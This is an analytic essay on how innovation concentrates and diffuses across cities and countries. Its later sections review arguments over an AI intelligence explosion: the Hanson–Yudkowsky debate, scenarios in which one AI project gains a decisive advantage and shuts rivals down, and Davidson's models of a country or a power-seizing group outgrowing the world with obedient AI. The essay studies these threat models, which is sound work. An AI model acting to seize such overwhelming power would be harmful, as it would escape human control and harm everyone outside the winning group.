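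Patent records going back to 1850 also show how concentration has changed. For the most complex quarter of technologies, the exponent rose from about 1.15 in 1870 to 1.55 by the 1930s and almost 1.8 by 2010. At 1.15, a city ten times as large produces 14 times as many patents, and at 1.8 it produces 63 times as many. For the least complex quarter, the exponent peaked around 1960 and later fell below 1.2. Cheap communication seems to have helped simpler work, but not the most complex work, leave the big cities.

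Machinery and textiles were the most geographically concentrated technologies in the mid-nineteenth century. Electrical inventions became much more concentrated after 1870, as did computing and medicine after 1950. Older technologies tended to spread out as they matured, but new ones kept replacing them in the large cities.

Scaling exponents describe large cities in general, so they can't explain why one particular city leads. In Kalyani and colleagues' data, only New York was among both the top five areas for patents and the top five for employment. The San Francisco Bay Area is much smaller than New York, yet its share of American patents rose from 12% in 2000 to more than 18% in 2015.

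### Do borders still slow the spread between cities?

Straccamore, Loreto and Gravino (2023), in *The geography of innovation dynamics*, looked at 2,865 metropolitan areas around the world. They recorded when organisations in each area first patented in each of 650 technical categories. After a category appeared in one city, other cities in the same country entered it sooner than foreign cities at the same distance. Within a country, distance made little difference up to about 1,000 kilometres.

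Straccamore and colleagues then tried to predict which categories a city would enter over the next ten years, using three clues: how similar a category was to those the city already had, how common it was in similar cities anywhere, and how common it was in the city's own country. The third clue was useful until the late 1990s. After that, its weight in the best predictions fell and eventually became negative. The researchers suggest that many cities had begun to follow similar cities abroad instead of national trends.

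The three weights had to add up to one, so the country's weight could have fallen just because the other two clues became more useful. The categories are also broad, and a single patent is enough for a city to enter one. Borders may have become less important for whether a city enters a field but stayed important for whether it becomes good at it.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

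Most countries rely on technologies invented elsewhere, so their incomes depend heavily on how soon and how widely they adopt them. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. An earlier version of the study reports that this lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet.

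Late arrival and low use are easy to confuse at any one moment. Suppose telephones reach country A in 1900, and the table shows telephone lines per million dollars of output. Country B gets them twenty years later but then uses them as much as A did. Country C gets them in 1900 but always has half as many as A.

| | 1920 | 1940 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: early, full use | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
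| B: late, full use | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| C: early, half use | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

In 1940, B and C look nearly the same. By 1980, B has caught up with A, while C has only reached A's 1920 level. Measured by level of use, C is then 60 years behind A, even though telephones arrived in both in the same year.

Comparisons of real countries often mix a technology's late arrival with its low use. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that Vietnam had as many personal computers for its size in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. The 14-year gap could reflect a late start, low use, or both.

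Comin and Mestieri found that newer technologies reach countries faster, but that the gap between the West and other countries in how intensively they use them has widened. Mechanical spindles for spinning cotton took 130 years on average to reach a country, and the internet took six. But the average country's intensity of use, adjusted for its income, was about 83% of the Western level for spindles and 47% for the internet. In their growth model, slow arrival explains about half of the widening income gap between the West and the rest of the world in the nineteenth century. After that, arrival times converged quickly. If the gap in intensity had not grown, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

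Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but both can be true. The gap in telephones may narrow every year while the internet, which started later, settles at a wider gap than telephones did.

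The newest technologies may not fit this pattern. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the gap in intensity was narrowing for mobile networks introduced since 1990. Fourth-generation (4G) networks reached countries within two years on average, and developing countries scored 35% higher than rich ones on intensity. However, the mobile data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. The method also compares use with the size of the economy, so a poor country with full coverage can easily score higher than a rich one. The figures are therefore weak evidence that people in developing countries use these networks heavily, though they are good evidence that the networks arrived quickly.

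### What fast followers achieved

Catch-up growth in East Asia is the best evidence that follower countries can gain from other countries' inventions. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did. It began to industrialise rapidly after a change of government in the 1860s, and it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as soon after their invention as the United States did. In 1870, Japan's income per person was 42% of the average for the countries now in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 1980 it was 26% above that average.

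Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the same even faster. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented before 1950 had often reached these economies later than they reached sub-Saharan Africa. The four adopted newer technologies about as quickly as OECD countries did, and their incomes per person grew by about 6% a year between 1960 and 1995. Latin American countries, by contrast, adopted the older technologies sooner than average and the newer ones later, and they fell behind in income as well.

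Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in when countries adopt new technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between them. Growth probably also speeds up adoption, because a country that is growing quickly can afford new machines sooner. Good schools or stable government might speed up both.

Catch-up growth brought Japan close to the frontier but not past the leader. In 1980 its income per person was still a third below that of the United States, and getting that far had taken more than a century. A leader's technology can help other countries grow very fast, as it did Japan, but most countries were slow to make full use of it.

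### Do rising powers invent more or adopt more?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that adoption also decides which of the leading countries comes out ahead, with the winner being the one that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. The usual view, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped popularise, is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries, or "leading sectors", such as cotton in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth.

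A small improvement across many industries can add more to an economy than rapid growth in one new industry. If a new industry makes up 3% of an economy and doubles its output, the whole economy grows by 3%. A technology that raises output by 10% in industries that make up 80% of the economy adds 8%.

In the Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding's first case is Britain, which developed a process for making cheap wrought iron in the late eighteenth century. Iron goods were never a large part of British exports, so the process did not bring in large monopoly profits. Its main effect on growth came after about 1815, once many industries had begun to use machines made of iron.

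Ding's second case is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and made sophisticated machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. But American manufacturers used machine tools in far more industries, which let them make products from standard, interchangeable parts. He credits American training in engineering. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded universities that taught practical subjects, and within a few decades the number of universities had grown from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but they concentrated on theory and had weaker links with industry.

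The third case is the competition between the United States and Japan in information technology. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because American businesses adopted computers more widely. On the standard account, Japan should have overtaken it, because by the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and in some kinds of computer chip. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a research institute in Brussels, that he began by looking for lessons for today's competition in AI, and that the evidence from all three cases was very different from the standard account.

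Three cases are not many, and the countries differed in other ways. The United States in 1870 had a huge internal market, abundant coal and iron, and millions of immigrants, any of which could have helped it overtake Britain. The winners were often strong inventors too, so it is hard to tell whether inventing a technology or using it widely mattered more. Britain led in both inventing and using cotton machinery, and American firms did much to invent the computer. Only the machine tool case separates the two explanations reasonably well, because the country that used the technology most widely was not the clear leader in developing it.

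Others object that power depends on more than productivity. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that great powers became dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate with Ding about his book, Drezner called Ding's argument an "apolitical theory". A country that controls something its rivals cannot do without, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines, can put pressure on them even if the industry adds little to the country's output. Ding's theory is better at explaining which economy grows faster than at explaining which government can coerce others.

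It is also uncertain how well the theory applies to AI. Ding said in 2022 that if AI followed earlier general-purpose technologies, its effect on national productivity might not appear for four decades. The job advertisements studied by Kalyani and colleagues give some support for a slow spread between industries. Jobs in new technologies spread much faster between urban areas than between industries, where the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

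But AI has reached most countries far faster than machine tools did. Fink and colleagues report that the American share of ChatGPT's traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% within a month. Many trained engineers were also needed to adapt earlier technologies to each industry. If AI systems can do much of that work, a country's supply of engineers may matter less than it did in Ding's cases.

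Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, concludes that no single country can monopolise a general-purpose technology. That may be true of its use, but the job advertisements suggest that a few places can keep much of the research, production and skilled work for decades after use has spread. This evidence comes from one country, where people can move freely. Between countries, visa rules and language could keep such work near its origin even longer, though a determined government could attract some of it sooner. The country where a technology starts can therefore expect to keep many of the best jobs in it, but may still grow more slowly than a rival that uses it more.

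## The argument over a local or a worldwide takeoff

In all the cases so far, people did the inventing, and knowledge spread as they learned from one another, changed employers and sold what they made. If AI systems took over the research that improves AI, a single project might make a long series of advances before anyone outside it had copied the first. Researchers call such a rapid rise in capability an intelligence explosion, or a takeoff.

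Hanson debated this possibility with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, mostly in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later exchanges. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sudden rise. Both men thought machine intelligence could speed up economic growth enormously. Hanson, extrapolating from his growth modes, thought the world economy might come to grow a hundred to a thousand times faster. But he expected the world economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put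 it at over 10%.

"Local" in this debate means inside one AI system or project, which is much narrower than one country. If five companies in California copied each other's advances and took off together, Hanson would be right that the takeoff was not local, even if no other country could keep up.

### Many small improvements

Hanson's case rests partly on how lumpy innovation is, meaning how much progress comes from a few large discoveries. Suppose a technology improves 32-fold. If this takes five discoveries that each double its performance, a team that makes one of them first has technology twice as good as its rivals'. If it takes a thousand discoveries that each add about 0.35%, the team would have to be 200 discoveries ahead to have the same lead.

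Hanson thought most technologies were like the second case. His main example was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could have pulled ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this one had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the team failed to pull ahead because its tools had done too little to improve its ability to invent.

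Hanson also argued that people who imagine a small group taking over the world forget how much any group depends on others. A project that kept its inventions to itself would still need other people's parts, software and knowledge, and would give up the income from selling its own. Its secrets would leak, and rivals who used similar designs could easily apply what they learned. These were among his reasons for expecting each economic transition to create less inequality than the one before.

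Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version of the argument. Hanson wrote that a local explosion would require a small team to find a very powerful set of improvements to AI design and keep it secret. The team's AI would then have to become better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined. He compared this to the plot of a comic book and gave fifteen reasons to doubt it. For example, 60 years of AI research suggested that a system's overall design made only a modest difference to its performance, and he thought progress in algorithms had mostly followed progress in hardware. Most of the fifteen reasons are brief assertions, and some are more about how human brains work than about AI.

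### Gains that build on themselves

Yudkowsky thought past technologies were a poor guide because none had improved the minds that did the inventing. People had invented farming, writing and science with much the same brains. An AI that found a better way to store memories, say, could rewrite itself to use it and would then be better at finding the next improvement.

He compared this to owning a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount each year. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially. An AI might do better still, because it could also raise the rate of return.

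In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. If that figure had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that could barely improve itself might similarly seem unimpressive until it passed a threshold, and might then improve very quickly.

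The time between rounds also matters for AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it the generation time and shows that capability cannot grow to infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Very fast growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten it. But Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

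In 2008 Yudkowsky illustrated how small a decisive lead might be. He imagined several states running simulated human researchers at ten thousand times normal speed, and one state finding a way to make them 50% faster, fifty minutes before the others. Its researchers would experience those fifty minutes as about a year. If they used the time to find two more improvements of 50%, they would be more than three times as fast as their rivals. He acknowledged that this would not happen if the states shared all their advances, or if each got most of its ideas from outside.

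Hanson replied that economies are already full of such loops. For example, better transport allows more specialisation, which leads to better transport. Yet growth has usually been exponential, with only a few jumps to a faster rate. A model in which two things speed each other up will always produce an explosion if it leaves out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's main evidence against diminishing returns was that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but can do vastly more. Hanson thought this was far from sufficient, and it is only one comparison. Humans can also learn from each other much better than chimpanzees can, which may account for a lot of the difference.

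### Why the leading country is not already far ahead

Yudkowsky argued that the country with the most knowledge need not pull further ahead every year, even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year at the time and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. But human ancestors kept pulling away from chimpanzees, because useful new genes in one species could not pass to the other. He thought the gains inside an AI project might be more like genes than like national know-how.

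He had two reasons to think so. AI researchers in 2008 used so many incompatible designs that an improvement to one system was often useless in another. And a project close to gaining great power might not publish its results, much as hedge funds hide their trading methods. If such a project were seven days ahead when its AI began to improve rapidly, that lead could grow into an enormous technological gap, and the project could then shut its rivals down.

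Yudkowsky also described the opposite extreme, in which many projects use similar designs and sell each other their improvements. An inventor would then gain more by selling an idea than by withholding it, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. Yudkowsky still expected something closer to a local takeoff, but open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this had shifted him "significantly" towards taking Hanson's scenario seriously.

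Even a worldwide takeoff might leave most people out. AI systems that trade improvements with each other cannot install them in human brains. Yudkowsky compared humans in this situation to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Hanson thought people could still benefit by owning property and shares, if the AI systems had reasons to respect property rights.

### Four premises

The argument for a local takeoff needs four premises, and Hanson disputes all of them to some degree.

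| Premise | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view |
|---|---|---|
| One project's gains are very large, or each makes the next easier | Likely once an AI can redesign itself | Unlikely, because most insights are small and finding more gets harder |
| Rivals are slow to learn of the gains or to use them | Likely, because designs differ and projects keep secrets | Unlikely, because successful designs become standard and information leaks |
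| The project needs little from outside | Plausible, because an AI can improve its own software and buy or steal computing power | Unlikely, because it needs other people's tools, content and money |
| The lead lasts long enough to become overwhelming | Days might be enough | Unlikely, because the rest of the world keeps innovating too |

A strong premise can make up for a weak one. In an example that even Yudkowsky considers too extreme to be plausible, a single trick gives its finder superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds. Leaks would hardly matter then, because nobody else would find the trick in those five seconds. If the gains took ten years, the project would have to keep its secrets and its funding throughout.

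Physical work makes the last two premises harder to satisfy. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that high intelligence speeds up research most when there are many possible hypotheses and the evidence is noisy. But under those conditions a researcher must also run many experiments, which take time. An AI trying to invent a new kind of factory might therefore need months of laboratory work, however fast it thought. The objection applies less to an AI that only rewrites software.

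### A gradual takeoff with one winner

The views of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later seemed to support Hanson's side of the debate. Christiano expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no project could get far enough ahead to dominate. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, accepted Christiano's premise but argued that there was still at least a 30% chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

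Kokotajlo started from the claim that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at 100 times faster, a four-month lead would. He thought leaks would not speed up nearly as much, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

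The leader also wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose everyone can use 100 published innovations, the leader has 10 secret ones, and each of ten rivals has five. The rivals have up to 50 secrets between them, but each can use only 105 innovations, while the leader can use 110. To get ahead of the leader, the rivals would have to share their secrets with each other without letting them leak.

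Christiano objected that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more research. A project that refused to sell would have less money and would soon have fewer inventions than its competitors. If it needed more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already have to account for a large part of world spending. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support an unprofitable company for years, and that DeepMind was then losing Google's parent company about a billion dollars a year. But he later accepted that sustaining such losses would be harder in a very fast-growing economy, where investors who earned nothing for three years would become poor relative to everyone else.

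Two ways around the problem came up in the discussion. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed much more about companies than about countries.

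Another participant pointed out that the Germany of 1939 depended on imported fuel and other supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided, so its tanks would soon have stopped. A country with far better AI but no source of chips might have a similar problem. Kokotajlo later said that his original argument contained a big mistake, although at least one reviewer thought its main claim still held.

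### What a lead of six months is worth

Part of Kokotajlo's argument is that the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage when output doubles faster. The table shows this advantage, 2^(*L*/*T*), for three doubling times (*T*) and a lag (*L*) of six months, which is roughly how far Chinese AI models have recently trailed American ones. The last column shows how short the lag would have to become to keep the advantage at its original level.

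| Doubling time | Leader's output with a six-month lag | Lag that keeps the leader 19% ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.19 times the follower's | Six months |
| One year | 1.41 times | Three months |
| Three months | 4 times | About three weeks |

A leader six months ahead of a follower has 19% more output if output doubles every two years, but four times as much if it doubles every three months, because six months is then enough time for two doublings.

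The lag may not stay at six months, however. It should shrink if the follower is behind because it has to repeat the leader's research, and its own AI systems speed that research up. Faster AI research may hardly help if the follower is behind because it has to build data centres or train engineers. A follower that steals the leader's code still has to learn to use it, which could take people months but much less time if AI can do the learning.

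A fourfold advantage in output also would not necessarily give a country control over others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a country with today's systems, but not over one only slightly behind. Military strength may depend mainly on the number of important weapons, such as drones, and a country can't multiply those just by improving its software. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that a lead of months could be decisive because, during an intelligence explosion, a few months might separate AI that is about as capable as humans from AI that is far more capable. The arithmetic can't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't show what a country could do with four times the output.

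### The predictions and AI in late 2026

Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time. Today's leading AI companies use vast amounts of computing power, which they could not have built without outside investors, chip makers and paying customers. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that an AI project depends heavily on the rest of the economy. But the expense also keeps most competitors out, and Yudkowsky listed a small number of leading projects as one of the conditions for a local takeoff.

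*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate, scores both men's predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead. In Hanson's favor, most developers had by then adopted the same basic model design, the transformer, so an improvement to one system often helped others. Yudkowsky did better on other points. Hanson had high hopes for Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which modern AI has made almost irrelevant. He also thought computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive before other forms of advanced AI.

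Some readers of that assessment disagreed with the scoring. One pointed out that language models cannot pass what they have learned directly to each other, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. This supports what Yudkowsky said about AI systems exchanging knowledge, but it gives less support to his case for a local takeoff, which requires that rival companies be unable to catch up. Rivals can hire each other's staff, read published research and train their own models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the frontier, and two of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day with nearly identical proofs. So far, leaks and parallel work have kept any one company from getting far ahead.

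The evidence on lumpiness is more mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's 2023 model GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements, as Hanson would have expected. In 2017, however, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good design can replace centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that narrow systems had always been able to do such things. Language models, which are far more general, learn from vast amounts of human writing.

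AI research has also begun to resemble the loop Yudkowsky described. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Yudkowsky imagined a single AI rewriting itself, whereas these systems work alongside thousands of employees at companies that sell their products worldwide. Still, it is much easier to believe than it was in 2008 that AI can speed up its own improvement.

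It is unclear whether the gains will compound strongly enough for an explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached the necessary level but are probably approaching it. The available estimates suggest that fully automated research would overcome diminishing returns, but they rely on limited data. It is also unclear how much computing power the experiments would need. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a new generation took three months, a rival six months behind would be two generations behind, which is a serious gap but would leave the rival some time to respond.

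How fast knowledge will leak once AI does most of the research is just as uncertain. Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know what those systems can do. Skilled people, from Samuel Slater to the founders of Fairchild, have often spread machines and methods by moving, but AI systems that do research will not leave for a competitor. However, a thief who copied such a system's files would have the equivalent of its owner's best researchers, and could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

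## Models in which a leader pulls away

The argument about a lead in AI depends on several unknown numbers, including how fast knowledge leaks, how sharply growth would speed up and how quickly robots could build more robots. Modelers have to choose values for these, so readers can see which choices produce the result. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson starts from a simple equation and asks whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Sytsma, in a study for RAND, uses thousands of computer simulations to find when a gap between two economies would keep widening.

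### Growth that speeds up

If two countries grow at the same steady percentage, their relative size never changes. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern. No country today can decide to double its workforce in a few years, but if AI and robots could do the work, a country could spend its output on building more of them and so produce more. Doubling the number of robots would double the rate at which they could build new ones, which by itself gives fast but steady growth. If the robots also help to improve technology, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that AI progress would accelerate at about 90% once machines had automated everything from AI software to chip factories. Their estimate leaves aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson acknowledges that most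 economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

To show what such growth does to a lead, Davidson uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of *k* × *Y*, so the larger it gets, the faster it grows. With *k* at 0.01, a leader with an output of 3 (in trillions of dollars, say) starts out growing by 3% a year and a follower with an output of 2 by 2%.

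| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 98% |

A few months later the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation can describe real growth only for a while. The follower moves along the same curve as the leader, always about 16 years and 8 months behind. The leader's share rises from 60% to 98% even though its lead in time stays the same.

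The result depends on how sharply growth speeds up. Davidson's equation is a special case of the equation Roodman fitted to world history, with the exponent *B* set to 1. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55. With that value, a leader that again starts at 3% annual growth would have a share of about 68% after 30 years, instead of 86%. Its share would still rise towards 100%, but later.

A more serious problem is that larger economies do not generally grow faster today. India's economy is much smaller than America's but grows faster, largely because India can buy and copy what others have invented. The equation leaves out trade and copying, and Davidson spends most of the essay adding them.

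### Why the leader would need half the world's output

Countries in a free-trading bloc grow like a single economy, because the growth of each depends on their combined output. Suppose the leader has an output of 3 and two other countries have 2 each. The leader would outgrow either of them alone. But if the other two trade freely with each other, they grow like an economy of 4. After 20 years, their combined output is 20 and the leader's is 7.5, so the leader's share of total output has fallen from 43% to 27%.

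Davidson concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. It might try to reach a majority by making favourable deals with one country after another, but Davidson doubts this would work, because the United States would itself shrink into insignificance without trade and so would lack the leverage to demand a larger share of the gains.

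A bloc could reach a majority of world output more easily than a single country could. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, so losing Australia would end their majority. Growth before the break could widen the margin, but the bloc would still depend on its members staying together.

Davidson also thinks the United States might come to produce most of the world's output alone, and uses Britain as a precedent. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. Multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give more than 100%, so Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now about 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or a share of about 73%. The same method takes China from 20% to two thirds.

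Working with odds is reasonable, and it makes little difference for shares as small as Britain's. The choice of dates matters much more. Britain's rise from 1500 includes two centuries before the first steam engine. Maddison's estimates for 1700 and 1870 imply that Britain's odds rose only about 3.3 times, and the same increase would take the United States to a 52% share. Using his estimates for 1820 and 1870 instead would take it to 38%.

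The analogy also assumes that going from 25% to 73% is as easy as going from 1% to 8%. Britain could trade with a world a hundred times its size. The United States would have to grow eight times as much as all its customers and suppliers put together, while still relying on them. One country could reach a majority if AGI has very large effects at home before it has much effect abroad, but Britain's history is weak evidence that this would happen.

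### Breaking off trade

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for some goods, such as advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss of trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would be unchanged and it could then outgrow the others. Because everyone would know this, the leader might get a trade deal that preserved its advantage without cutting off trade. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, which Davidson considers more likely.

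The equation partly supports the claim that the loss would be brief. An economy that fell from 3 to 1 would need 67 years to recover, but one that fell from 30 to 10 would need less than seven, because it would be growing much faster. However, there is no reason everyone should lose equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output. If its output falls to a third while everyone else's falls by half, the leader has exactly half of what remains and no longer has a majority.

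### Could a country keep its technology to itself?

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and it is hard to stop them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per problem. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of the one they use, and a foreign company that buys a robot can take it apart.

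The leader's own companies would have little reason to stop foreigners from learning from their products. When an American firm sells a robot to a German factory, the firm keeps the whole price, but German engineers learn how the robot works and America's overall lead shrinks. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many profitable sales or charge foreigners for what they would learn. This would make Americans poorer for a time and shut out other democracies, so it would probably be unpopular.

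Banning sales would also be expensive because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. If the first advanced robots come from existing factories abroad, as in Forethought's German example, the next generation of robots will also start out spread around the world.

The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, because allies with a common ideology still quarrel over trade.

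Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block the diffusion of technology. Such an effort would most likely come from a group of allies led by the United States, which would extend today's controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also come from a small group that seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run it. If an alliance led the effort, technology would presumably keep spreading among its members, so the result would be a dominant bloc of dozens of countries rather than one dominant country.

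### Making a temporary lead permanent

Technology may eventually reach its physical limits. The leader would then stop growing, and others could catch up, even if it took decades. Forethought describes how the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others.

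If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, a country with 60% of world output would end up with 60% of the solar system's resources. Its share would not rise, but other countries could no longer reduce it by catching up in technology. The share would rise only if being first or largest let a country claim more than its output warranted, and Davidson leaves open whether that would happen. Other countries would also have an obvious reason to interfere before the leader finished claiming resources.

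Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace replied to Davidson that economic size doesn't give a country control over a nuclear power. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson conceded that the essay should have addressed this, but suggested that a country so far ahead might develop technology to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

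### Would a few months be enough?

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson was too cautious. He thought China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion six months before anyone else and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This assumes an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. He argued, as he had earlier about leaks, that foreign engineers would copy products at human speed, and by the time they succeeded the products would be obsolete.

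Davidson answered that the followers could use their own AI to copy the leader, but he accepted that AI six months behind might not be good enough. In such a fast explosion, he estimated, the leader might have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, who would also be much smarter and think four times as fast. Rivals would catch up once the leader ran out of ways to improve its software. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could have more than half of the world's useful physical capital by then, but Davidson doubts that machines could multiply so quickly.

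Kokotajlo noticed a problem with his Israel example. He had imagined Israel with 5% of the world's computing power and the United States with more than ten times as much, which would probably let the Americans catch up quickly. To stay ahead, a small country would therefore need a large share of the world's chips, or rivals who were slow to use theirs. Its government would also need to work closely with the AI company, because a company that sold to customers everywhere might become enormously rich without making the rest of Israel's economy grow faster than other countries' economies.

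In a rough calculation, Davidson considered a company that acquires $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion in productive physical capital and has nine months before its rivals catch up. To exceed $400 trillion in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson later decided that the nine months should start at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots. That makes success more plausible, but he still thought it unlikely. ASML, for example, could refuse to sell its machines cheaply and wait six months to deal with a rival.

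Which countries could lead also depends on how much of AI development has to speed up. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Who would gain most power |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the United States |
| Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Many months to make enough new chips | Also chip companies in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
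| The number of chip factories | Years to build a factory | Countries with a lot of industry and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states |

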